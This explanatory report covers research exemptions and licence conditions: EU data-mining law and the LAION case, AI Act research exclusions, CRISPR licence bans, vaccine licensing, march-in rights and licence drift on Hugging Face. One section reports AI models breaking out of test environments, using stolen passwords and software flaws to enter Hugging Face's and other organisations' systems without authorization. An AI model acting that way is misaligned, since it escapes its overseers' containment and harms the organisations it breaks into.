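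Anyone else, including a company building a product, may also mine works they can lawfully access, but must delete the copies once they no longer need them for mining. The owner can opt out by reserving the rights "in an appropriate manner", which for material published online means in a machine-readable form.

A lawsuit in Hamburg tested both rules. The photographer Robert Kneschke sold pictures through the agency Bigstock, whose website terms forbade downloading them with automated programs. In 2021 LAION, a small German nonprofit, was compiling LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion links to images with their captions. Its software downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs to check whether the picture matched its description, and Kneschke sued over that copy.

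The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exemption. The court considered compiling a dataset a step towards later research, even though it produces no new knowledge by itself. LAION had published the dataset free of charge, and the court found it irrelevant that companies could use it too. Kneschke had pointed to LAION's links with AI companies, but the court saw no proof that any of them had decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its work. In passing, the judges suggested that an opt-out written in ordinary English might count as machine-readable, because software could now interpret it.

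The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and permitted a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. It accepted the research defence and also held that the general mining rule protected LAION, because the technology of 2021 could not reliably have recognised Bigstock's plain-English terms as a reservation of rights. A company that made the same copy in 2021 could also have relied on the general mining rule. That argument would be harder to make today, when language models can read a website's terms.

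### When a company trains a product on research data

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, was trained on images listed in LAION-5B, a dataset from the nonprofit LAION. Stability AI had helped fund LAION. The writer Andy Baio called this sort of arrangement "data laundering" because a nonprofit collects the material under the rules for research and a company then profits from it.

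The company's defenders can point out that EU lawmakers expected commercial mining and wrote a rule for it. The lawmakers also wanted universities to work with companies, and society gets little from public research that nobody may turn into a product. LAION lawfully published a list of web links, not copies of the pictures. If the company downloads the pictures itself and respects every valid opt-out, a photographer is no worse off than if the company had found the links on its own.

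The case against applying the exemption is strongest when the company receives the copies or a finished model instead of a list. A photographer can refuse to let a company copy a photograph but cannot refuse a qualifying research body. If that body may copy the photograph, train a model on it and give the model to the company, the right to refuse protects the photographer very little. The research rule also lets an organisation keep its copies only for research purposes, which suggests that the organisation cannot pass them on for product development.

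On the better reading, each new copy needs its own legal basis, so a company that downloads the pictures again cannot rely on LAION's status as a research body. The European Commission also requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. The dataset's licence may add further conditions.

Passing on a trained model is harder to classify, because courts disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that the text and data mining rules did not excuse those copies. The same month, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy under British law because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. If the Munich approach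 prevails, a company that takes over a university's model may face a copyright problem that the university did not.

### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

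A product can't qualify for the exclusion in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, which requires science to be the system's only purpose. Article 2(8) has no such condition, and *Recital 25*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, expressly extends the Article 2(8) exclusion to "product-oriented" research. A company with thousands of paying customers can therefore claim that exclusion for its next model. Under the recital, any AI system outside the two exclusions remains subject to the Act, even if scientists use it in their research.

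Academics can lose the research exemption without selling anything. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the drafters overlooked researchers' habit of posting the code and models from their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and that researchers who do so may be liable under the Act. Releasing a model, even for free, can count as placing it on the market, but only if the release happens in the course of a commercial activity.

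A company may also lose the research exclusion before it launches anything. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that a company can put a system into service by using it internally, for example to speed up its own product development, though it acknowledges that the question is open. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives this argument some support. A model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones.

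### The 2026 dispute over escaped agents

In July 2026 two companies disclosed that AI models had broken out of their tests. *AI Briefing*, a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes how two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, escaped a sealed environment while looking for the answers to a security test. They used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organizations without authorization.

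Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests covered, among other subjects, whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act even covers models that escape.

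Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The official's side compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

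The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but Article 2(8) bases the exclusion on the stage of the work and does not mention its effects. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which describes a planned field trial better than an unintended break-in.

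The Commission has a stronger argument from the Act's rules on risk assessment. In its explanation of the Act, it accepts Article 2(8) "as a general matter" but says that some duties necessarily begin during development. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the models' development as well as their use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the same view, and treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. On this argument, the breach would be a poor assessment of the risks of testing, and the escape would be evidence of it. However, the guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

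The argument is also stronger for some models than for others. If a model was already available in the EU when it escaped, Article 2(8) no longer excluded tests of it. If the company was preparing the model for sale, the Commission can argue that the duties had begun. The argument is weakest for a model that the company used only in experiments and never meant to release. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, so the cases may depend on what each company planned to do with its models.

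The Commission has not yet taken a position. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson on 6 December as saying that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. They said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion, if it applies, protects the companies only from the AI Act. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face break-in.

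### Who acts, why, and at what stage

A research exemption may depend on who is acting, the purpose of the work, or the stage it has reached. These change at different times as the work is commercialized.

| Exemption | What it depends on | Effect of a commercial transition |
|---|---|---|
| US experimental use | Purpose: curiosity, with no link to the user's business | Little in law, since universities rarely qualify anyway; a lawsuit becomes more likely |
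| US drug-testing safe harbour | Purpose: information for a drug regulator | None until the company sells the drug |
| European experimental use | Purpose: learning about the invention itself | None until experiments give way to production |
| EU data mining by research bodies | Who acts, and a scientific purpose | Lost when a company takes over the work |
| EU data mining by anyone | Lawful access and no valid opt-out | None |
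| AI Act, Article 2(6) | Purpose: science alone | Lost when the model also serves a product |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | Stage: before market release or service | Lost at launch, or possibly at first internal use |

These moments can be far apart, as in the case of Tern, the invented enzyme-design model. Suppose the university group trained it on journal articles under the EU's research rule. Once some of the scientists found their company, they can't rely on that rule for new copies, even if they run the same program on the same articles the next day. They must check whether publishers have opted out, and some will have. Their tests of Tern 2 can stay outside the AI Act until launch, provided the company doesn't put it to use internally first. If they experiment on a patented enzyme to learn how to improve it, a German court would probably allow that for as long as they are still experimenting.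 An American court probably wouldn't, unless the enzyme might become a drug and the results would belong in an FDA application.

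## Can a university bind the companies that license its patents?

A university can bind a company that needs its patent by attaching conditions to the licence. It is harder to bind the company's partners and customers, or to enforce a condition when doing so would cost the university money.

The Broad Institute, a nonprofit research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, is an unusually well-documented example. It controls many patents on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and since 2014 it has licensed them to companies on terms that forbid certain uses.

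### How a licence carries a restriction

A patent licence usually covers only a stated "field of use". Editas Medicine's *License Agreement* (2014) with Harvard and Broad gave the company, which develops CRISPR treatments, exclusive rights to sell products that prevent or treat human disease by altering or targeting genes. The exclusive licence excludes most work on livestock and the modification of animals to grow organs for human patients. A company that uses a patent outside its permitted field infringes it, as a company with no licence would, and the owner can ask a court for damages or an order to stop. A licence may also include an explicit promise not to use the patent for some purpose, and breaking that promise is a breach of contract.

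The restriction must also bind the company's partners. Editas may sublicense its rights, but every sublicence has to be consistent with the main contract. If a partner does something the contract forbids Editas to do, Editas is in breach, so it has a strong reason to choose its partners carefully and monitor them. Partners generally can't sublicense the rights again unless Harvard and Broad agree. If the main licence ends, the sublicences end with it, although a partner may be entitled to a new licence directly from the institutions.

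Editas must also promptly send Harvard and Broad a signed copy of each sublicence. It may black out the gene a partner is working on and other confidential technical details, but not anything the institutions reasonably need to check that the sublicence follows the rules. Harvard and Broad may use the copies only to monitor compliance and enforce their rights.

The same terms can reach people who never negotiated with Broad. Sigma-Aldrich sells CRISPR products to laboratories under a licence from Broad, and under its *CRISPR/Cas9 Limited Use Label License*, buyers accept the conditions by using the product. A buyer who breaks the conditions loses the right to use the product immediately and must then destroy it, along with any cells or animals made with it and their descendants. The buyer must also notify Sigma-Aldrich in writing.

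Britain's Medical Research Council sells genetically modified mice on similar terms, which it publishes with its *Caribou Limited Use Label License*. The terms for Broad's patents cover each mouse and its offspring. They also let Broad enforce some provisions in its own name, although it is not a party to the sale.

Broad can read a sublicence, but it can't easily see what a scientist does with a kit or a mouse. It may also hesitate to act on a breach, because it and Harvard receive fees, royalties and shares under the Editas contract.

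### The four CRISPR bans

Broad's chief business officer set out three bans for agriculture in 2016 (Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*). The first covers gene drives, which make a gene pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it might also disrupt ecosystems.

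Broad also prohibited companies from creating sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. Nobody had sold such seeds, and in 2000 the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended a moratorium on developing them. Broad's ban does not apply to plants that are naturally sterile.

The tobacco ban has two exceptions. Scientists often use tobacco plants as a model for basic research, and companies can use them to manufacture proteins for medicines. Rozen permitted both, as long as the research was not aimed at selling tobacco. The concern was that companies would otherwise use gene editing to increase smoking.

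The fourth ban, in biomedical licences, is on editing the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos). Editas agreed in 2014 not to modify human germ cells or embryos for any purpose, according to *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017). The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* still rules out licences for human germline editing. Broad says it has granted more than 200 non-exclusive gene-editing licences since 2014.

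Guerrini and colleagues also count the exclusion of animal organs from Editas's licence as a socially beneficial restriction, but the contract makes that reading less certain. It gives Editas a second, non-exclusive licence "for all purposes", which excludes animal organs and livestock only for one group of Harvard's patents. If the institutions had objected to this work on ethical grounds, they would probably have excluded it for all the patents. They may instead have wanted to license that market to somebody else.

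The agricultural bans are a weak test of whether a university can resist a determined licensee, because their first licensee had little interest in doing what they prohibited. Monsanto took Broad's first agricultural licence in September 2016. Its head of biotechnology, Tom Adams, said that gene drives and sterile seeds "are not things we wanted to do with the technology anyway", according to Scientific American's *Monsanto Nets First CRISPR License to Modify Crops*. But Adams also called gene drives tempting and said that Monsanto would avoid them "until we know how to control it". Under the licence, Monsanto can't decide alone to start using them.

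The bans also have a large gap, because much of the work on gene drives takes place in universities, and academic and nonprofit researchers need no written licence from Broad. They have therefore not signed a contract containing the bans. Guerrini and colleagues describe a plan by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist, to use gene-drive patents against academics who did not disclose their research plans and the safety and ethical issues involved. After *Madey v. Duke*, an American university would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the work was only research.

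### Did every ban survive the joint licence?

By 2017 a company that wanted to edit crops with CRISPR faced two main groups of patents. Broad and its partners controlled one. DuPont Pioneer, a seed company now part of Corteva, held exclusive agricultural rights to the other, which included patents from the University of California, the University of Vienna and Vilnius University. Pioneer approached Broad for a licence, and in October the two agreed to offer both groups of patents to other companies in a single non-exclusive licence.

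Public descriptions of the joint CRISPR licence differ in which excluded uses they name. The joint announcement, reprinted almost in full in Feedstuffs' *DuPont Pioneer, Broad Institute partner on CRISPR licensing in ag*, says the licence excludes applications "including" gene drives and tobacco products for human use, but does not mention sterile seeds. The Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*, published at the same time, says the licence follows Broad's ethical restrictions and names all three uses.

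| Document | Gene drives | Sterile seeds | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozen, 2016 | Banned | Banned, except in naturally sterile plants | Banned, with exceptions for basic research and for making other products |
| Joint announcement, 2017 (Feedstuffs) | Banned | Not mentioned | Products for human use banned |
| Broad Institute, 2017 | Banned | Banned | Products for human use banned |
| Corteva's *CRISPR-Cas* web page | Banned | Not mentioned | Products for human consumption banned |
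| Broad Institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* | Banned | Banned | Increasing consumption banned |

Broad says that every agricultural ban carried over to the joint licences, and the other documents don't contradict this. The word "including" shows that the announcement's list was incomplete, and Corteva says the joint licences are consistent with Broad's ethical restrictions. But Corteva's summary omits the sterile-seed ban, the one that most directly limits how a seed company like Corteva can make money. None of these documents quotes the clause itself, so the evidence for that ban is Broad's word and Corteva's general assurance. The germline ban did not need to carry over, because the joint licences cover crops.

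The joint licence has continued since DuPont Pioneer became part of Corteva. Food Online (2026) reported in August that Corteva and Broad had given a dryland crops research institute long-term rights to use CRISPR for small farmers in Asia and Africa. Some of these licences let the owners set further terms later. According to IRRI (2020), the free licence that the International Rice Research Institute took in 2020 allowed it to use the technology for research but not to sublicense it, and required a further agreement before it distributed any edited rice.

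### The case for ethical licences, and the objections

Guerrini and colleagues urge other inventors to follow Broad's example. They argue that a patent owner can act quickly because it needs nobody else's consent, and that as the inventor it may be the first to see how people could misuse the technology. A court can enforce a licence, whereas professional guidelines usually lack legal force. The parties can also write a narrower restriction than a legislature would, and a company that has negotiated a term may be more willing to respect it.

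They acknowledge that a company will pay less for a licence that forbids profitable uses, so a university that depends on the income may not want to "play ethicist". Some patent owners will also feel unqualified to judge what is good for distant communities.

A deeper objection is that Broad, an unelected private institute, is making public policy. People who live with malaria had no vote on whether it should permit gene drives. *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* observes that scholars had largely neglected what governing through patents means for democracy, but concludes that patent licensing law is one of the main democratic ways to control gene editing, partly because the public could take part more directly. Guerrini and colleagues argue that licences should supplement public regulation rather than replace it, and that patent owners should publish their restrictions and reasons,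 as Broad did.

People can criticize a ban once it is published, but they can't change it. The objection is therefore weakest where a public body has already taken a position, as the UN convention had on sterile seeds. It is stronger for gene drives, because a blanket ban rules out beneficial uses as well as dangerous ones, and the public had barely begun to debate the technology. A ban that lasts until a legislature decides is easier to defend than one meant to be permanent.

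Rival patent owners could also license similar technology without the restrictions. This was a real possibility in 2016, when DuPont told reporters it was "unable to disclose" whether its own CRISPR agreement allowed gene drives. Companies can also use older gene-editing methods that Broad's patents don't cover. The University of California has challenged Broad's patents, and if Broad lost them, it would lose its power to impose the bans.

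Several rivals have adopted some of the same terms. Caribou Biosciences, which licenses the University of California's patents, forbids buyers of the Medical Research Council's mice from editing the human germline or making gene drives. Sigma-Aldrich imposes the germline, gene-drive and tobacco bans on customers who use its own CRISPR patents. Neither company's licence mentions sterile seeds. Both licences are for research products, so they don't show what either company would allow a large commercial partner to do.

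A company that wants both main groups of patents for crops also has a good reason to accept the joint terms. IRRI said in 2020 that no other provider offered the same technology under less restrictive conditions. But Broad and Pioneer each kept the right to license their own patents separately, so Broad can't guarantee that its bans apply to Pioneer's patents.

Finally, license restrictions end when the patents expire. The University of California's main CRISPR patents run until March 2033 and several of Caribou's until 2034. Guerrini and colleagues see this as an advantage because a temporary ban gives governments time to decide without letting a private owner set the rules permanently. But if governments have passed no law on gene drives in crops by the mid-2030s, companies will be free to use the original technique to make them, although later patents may still cover improved versions.

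A patent licence also does little to restrain someone who doesn't want one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A Chinese court sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally. A patent owner could at most have sued him for infringement after the children were born.

### Oxford's vaccine and the promise outside the contract

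Broad also put some of its promises about access into its contracts. The Editas licence reserves the right of universities, governments and nonprofits to use the patents for research. In licences for human treatments, Broad, Harvard and MIT also use what they call "inclusive innovation". After an initial period, another company can propose to work on a gene that the main licensee is neglecting. If the main licensee neither shows that it is already working on the gene nor commits money to a programme, the institutions may license the patents to the newcomer for that gene. Editas can't refuse such a request just to avoid competition.

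The University of Oxford did not write its promise on Covid-19 licensing into its contract with the drug company AstraZeneca. In April 2020, as Oxford's scientists were developing a vaccine, its technology transfer company announced that by default it would offer non-exclusive, royalty-free licences for pandemic-related inventions. These would go to organisations that supplied the resulting products free, at cost or with a small margin, for as long as the pandemic lasted. At the end of the month Oxford announced a partnership with AstraZeneca, which received exclusive rights to the vaccine.

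Oxford said it needed a partner able to run large trials and to make and distribute the vaccine worldwide. The Gates Foundation, a major funder of vaccines for poor countries, had also urged the university to work with an experienced company. These were serious reasons, because a vaccine made in living cells is hard to copy from a patent alone. A manufacturer also needs the cells, the production method and people who know how to use it, none of which an open licence would have supplied.

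Oxford needed a manufacturer, but that alone does not explain why the licence had to be exclusive. The university could in principle have given AstraZeneca the leading role and kept the right to license other producers. AstraZeneca would then have faced more competition for materials and customers, and might have invested less.

Some of the original promise survived in the new agreement. AstraZeneca agreed to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and permanently in low- and middle-income countries. It also shared the technology with other manufacturers, including the Serum Institute of India, which agreed in June 2020 to supply a billion doses to those countries. But AstraZeneca now chose the manufacturers, whereas under Oxford's April policy any qualified producer could have asked the university for a licence.

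The price promise also depended on who decided the pandemic was over. In November 2021 AstraZeneca said it would begin to earn a modest profit on new orders, while keeping the non-profit price for poorer countries. The World Health Organization did not end its Covid-19 emergency until May 2023. The permanent promise about price did not oblige AstraZeneca to keep making the vaccine, and in May 2024 the company began withdrawing it worldwide, citing a surplus of newer vaccines.

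For this vaccine, Oxford dropped its promise of open licensing and kept a narrower one about price. The original promise allowed exceptions, since it described open licensing as a default and not a guarantee. A manufacturer hoping for a licence had no contract with Oxford and probably no way to sue.

### N-Data and a change of owner

A promise made outside a contract can sometimes bind even a later owner of the patent. In 1994 the chip maker National Semiconductor wanted the IEEE, a professional body that sets technical standards, to include its technology in a new standard for computer networks. The technology let two devices automatically agree on the fastest way to communicate. National promised in a letter that, for a single payment of $1,000, it would license its patents on the technology to anyone who used the standard. The IEEE adopted the technology, and manufacturers built it into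 millions of devices.

National later sold the patents to Vertical Networks, which knew about the letter. In 2002 Vertical told the IEEE that it would offer different terms, and it began seeking much higher payments from manufacturers. The patents then passed to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), which also knew about the promise and kept demanding the higher payments.

In 2008 the FTC accused N-Data of unfair competition and an unfair practice. By the time Vertical changed the terms, manufacturers could no longer switch to another technology without making products incompatible with existing equipment. N-Data settled and agreed not to enforce the patents against any manufacturer without first offering it the $1,000 licence.

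The FTC is a more useful enforcer because, as N-Data shows, it can act against more than misleading statements. The complaint depended on manufacturers having relied on the original promise when they could still have chosen an alternative, even though Vertical had since openly announced new terms. A laboratory that built its work on a university's public promise of free access might make a similar argument.

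Such a case would be hard to win. The FTC's commissioners voted only three to two to bring the N-Data case, and because N-Data settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right. National had stated an exact price and made its promise to win a particular decision from the IEEE. Oxford's policy was more general, and it changed within weeks, before manufacturers could have invested much because of it. A university that wants its promise to survive a sale would do better to require the buyer to accept the promise in writing.

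### Why the Nine Points and march-in rights bind so weakly

In March 2007 a group of leading American universities published *Nine Points to Consider in Licensing University Technology*. Among other things, it encouraged universities to keep the right to use their own inventions for research, make research tools widely available, and consider the needs of patients in poor countries. Many other institutions later endorsed it.

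The declaration only asks universities to consider these points. A university that signs it and then grants an unrestricted exclusive licence breaks no contract, and the declaration created no body to investigate complaints. *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* (So, Sampat and colleagues, 2008) adds that the declaration deals almost entirely with licensing and does not help universities decide whether they need a patent at all.

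Money probably explains part of this caution, though most universities earn little from patents. American universities, hospitals and research institutes received $1.85 billion from licensing in 2006, compared with $43.58 billion in research funding, and a few institutions took most of the licensing income. Most universities could therefore attach conditions to most of their patents without losing much money. They are most tempted to leave conditions out for the rare invention that might earn a fortune, which is often the one that matters most to the public.

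Universities can write demanding terms when they want to. The University of Wisconsin's patent foundation sought royalties on any product that companies developed through research on its embryonic stem cells. But So and colleagues found that neither universities nor government agencies had sought terms requiring reasonable prices for the resulting products.

Under the march-in provisions of the Bayh-Dole Act, a federal agency that funded an invention can require the patent owner or its exclusive licensee to license another company. The agency may do so if, for instance, nobody is taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, or if the licensee is not meeting a health or safety need. The Editas contract expressly makes the company's rights subject to this law.

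By 2008 no agency had ever used its march-in power, and agencies had rejected every petition to do so. According to So and colleagues, the procedure is to blame. A patent owner can challenge a march-in order at once and suspend it until the litigation ends, which may take years, so starting the process does little for an agency that wants a second manufacturer quickly. Agencies had not acted even when an exclusive licence had clearly held back an invention's development.

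A later case, over the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, followed the same pattern. Scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles had invented the drug with federal support, and patients petitioned the government to march in because Xtandi cost far more in the United States than in other rich countries. The National Institutes of Health refused in 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that the process would take too long, given the time left on the patents, to be an effective way of lowering the price.

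The government could not enforce most research commitments through march-in rights, even if it used them freely. These rights exist mainly to get inventions used, and they work by adding licensees. If a seed company used Broad's patents to build a gene drive, Broad would have to enforce its ban itself, because an agency could hardly claim that the company was neglecting the invention, and licensing a second company would not stop the first.

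## Do conditions on research datasets and AI models reach the products built on them?

Judging by the licence labels, conditions on datasets and models usually do not reach the products built on them. Researchers who put a dataset or model online can attach conditions to it, as the Broad Institute did with its CRISPR patents, but most people who download the files never deal with the researchers. Audits of public code have found that restrictive conditions mostly disappear from the labels before the work reaches an application, which researchers call licence drift. It is much harder to find out whether developers then do what the conditions forbade.

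### Non-commercial terms and behavioural-use licences

A non-commercial term lets people use a dataset or model for research but not for business. Microsoft attached one to MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs. Other researchers use a standard version from Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes copyright licences anyone can use.

A behavioural-use licence usually allows commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences as a way for developers to set "legally enforceable" limits on the use of their systems, based on their own view of responsible use. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, give the example of BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience. The model's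 licence forbids using it to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether somebody will commit a crime.

These licences spread quickly on Hugging Face, from 0.5% of licensed repositories in September 2022 to 7% four months later, according to Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found these or similar licences outside the RAIL family on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* found no licence on almost 70% of about 2.9 million models in 2026. But popular models tend to have one, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads were shifting from models with unrestricted licences to models whose licences include acceptable-use policies.

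A company that trains a commercial model on a dataset licensed only for non-commercial use fairly clearly breaks the dataset's terms. It is less clear whether those terms also bind someone who downloads a model that a researcher trained on the data. Dataset creators can settle this by choosing a licence that explicitly covers trained models, but many don't. If the model itself has a non-commercial licence, nobody should sell an application that contains it, whatever licence the developer puts on the rest of the code.

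Behavioural-use licences usually require users to pass the terms on. Anyone who shares Google's Gemma models, or a modified version, must give each recipient a copy of Google's terms. Application developers can choose a different licence for their own code but must still include the model's terms.

### The 2025 audit

To see whether licence conditions carry over from datasets and models to software, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models for *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They then searched GitHub for Python files containing the name of any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and checked that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This linked the models to nearly 140,000 software projects. A scanning program identified each project's licences, and the researchers' own software, LicenseRec, compared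 them with the model's licence.

Both licences could be classified for 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 128,568 of these, or 35.5%, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. In nearly all of the conflicts, the model had restrictive terms and the project had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with the work as long as they keep the copyright notice.

| Type of licence on the model | Main condition | Links in which the project had the same type |
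|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Keep the copyright notice | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Release the whole derived work on the same terms | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | No business use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | Release modified versions on the same terms | 1.7% |
| Model-specific | No listed harmful uses; pass the terms on | 0.4% |

The model-specific group includes the RAIL licences and Meta's terms for its Llama models. Projects that replaced a model-specific licence with a permissive one account for about 30 percentage points of the 35.5% conflict rate. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's rules for comparing licences, which do not cover model-specific licences, the conflict rate on the same links fell to 3.2%.

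The 35.5% figure therefore depends on the view that an application must carry its model's licence. That is a fair reading of the licences when the developer distributes the model with the application. But the audit searched for code that loads a model by name, and such code can download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. A developer who puts the MIT License on such a program may mean it to cover only their own code, and the restrictions are still on the model's page. Some of the conflicts are probably missing notices rather than attempts to remove the model's restrictions.

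The follow-up study *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. In chains where all three had a recognisable licence, model-specific licences carried over in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The 4.2% is higher than the 0.4% reported in 2025, perhaps because the new sample included only models that declare their training data.

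Copyleft licences showed the reverse pattern, surviving 0.9% of the first steps and 39% of the second. Copyleft is demanding, since developers must release the whole application on the same terms, but programmers have known it for decades and have tools that check for it. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain much of the loss of behavioural-use licences.

### StarCoder through two reuse steps

StarCoder, a code-writing model from the BigCode research project, has a behavioural-use licence. Of the 321 applications in the 2026 study that used StarCoder and had a recognisable licence, only seven had a licence in the same category.

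Suppose that other developers fine-tune StarCoder (train it further for a narrower task) to produce 100 new models, and each goes into one application. The audits don't report how many models derived from StarCoder keep its licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face in which one was derived from the other, and found that the licence had changed in about 15% of them. If the same rate applies here, 85 of the 100 new models would keep the restrictions. If developers who build on those 85 also behave like the ones who used StarCoder directly, of whom 2.2% kept its type of licence, about two of the 100 applications would carry the restrictions.

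Both assumptions are rough. The 15% average includes permissive licences, and Laufer and colleagues found that most changes relaxed the terms, so restrictive licences may be dropped more often. But a higher rate would barely change the result. If half of the new models dropped the licence, one application would keep it instead of two.

A company that wanted to use one of the other 98 applications for something StarCoder's licence forbids would find no warning in it. Losing the label doesn't cancel any legal duty the licence created, though, and the applications might all be harmless. Most would probably be ordinary programming tools.

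### What the "permissive washing" audit measured

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains from dataset to application and reported that 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models lacked the required licence text. Those percentages cover only the 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models in chains where every item had a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). These licences don't forbid any particular use, but they require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and the copyright notice. Most uploaders had given only the licence's name.

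The audit therefore found missing paperwork. A developer who trusts the label may lack clear legal permission, although an owner who chose the MIT license seems unlikely to sue over a missing file. The figures are not evidence that anyone used a model for surveillance or broke a non-commercial term, because the licenses they cover ban neither surveillance nor commercial use.

Restrictions may disappear because developers are careless about licence paperwork. On GitHub, where programmers usually put a licence file in every project, 91.9% of the applications included the full licence text. On Hugging Face, the licence is mainly a tag on the model's page. Even the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample had complete paperwork for only 7 of their 462 datasets and models. When a model did have complete paperwork, only 5.75% of its links to applications preserved the copyright notice.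 Developers who routinely leave out a notice that is easy to include may also leave out a RAIL licence without having decided to ignore its bans.

### Face datasets after their withdrawal

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied the use of three datasets for recognising faces or people by analysing nearly 1,000 papers that cited them. They also found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three kept Microsoft's condition that people use the data only for non-commercial research, while the other 18 had licences that allow commercial use.

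Peng and colleagues had weaker evidence that companies actually used such models, and they call it tentative and anecdotal. It came from 14 online posts asking whether it was legal to use models trained on non-commercial data. One reply said that more or less everyone assumed dataset licences did not apply to the models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI, passed on legal advice that a model might be different enough from its data for commercial use to be acceptable, but would not give an official answer.

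Withdrawing a dataset did not stop people using it either. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M in April 2019, days after critics raised ethical concerns, and told the press that "the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC, a Duke University dataset for tracking people across several cameras, went offline the same month. Copies or derived versions of both remained online, and neither dataset's creators clearly told users to stop. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset or its derivatives, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times in 2020 and DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times. Microsoft's takedown also removed the page showing the MS-Celeb-1M licence, which prohibited redistribution of the data.

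The later audits found the same loss of labels on a much larger scale. In the 2025 audit, only 20.7% of non-commercial licences carried over from dataset to model. In the 2026 follow-up, none of the 89 models trained on wukong100m, a dataset that prohibits commercial use, kept the restriction.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that much of computer vision relies on, lost its non-commercial condition even earlier in the chain. Its creators allowed only non-commercial research and education, but Jewitt and colleagues had to class the main version on Hugging Face as having no identifiable licence. They traced that version to 243 models, 208 of which had a definite licence, and then to 1,709 applications. Neither audit checked whether anyone sold a product, so the two audits add little to what Peng and colleagues knew about commercial use.

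### Why the conditions are hard to enforce

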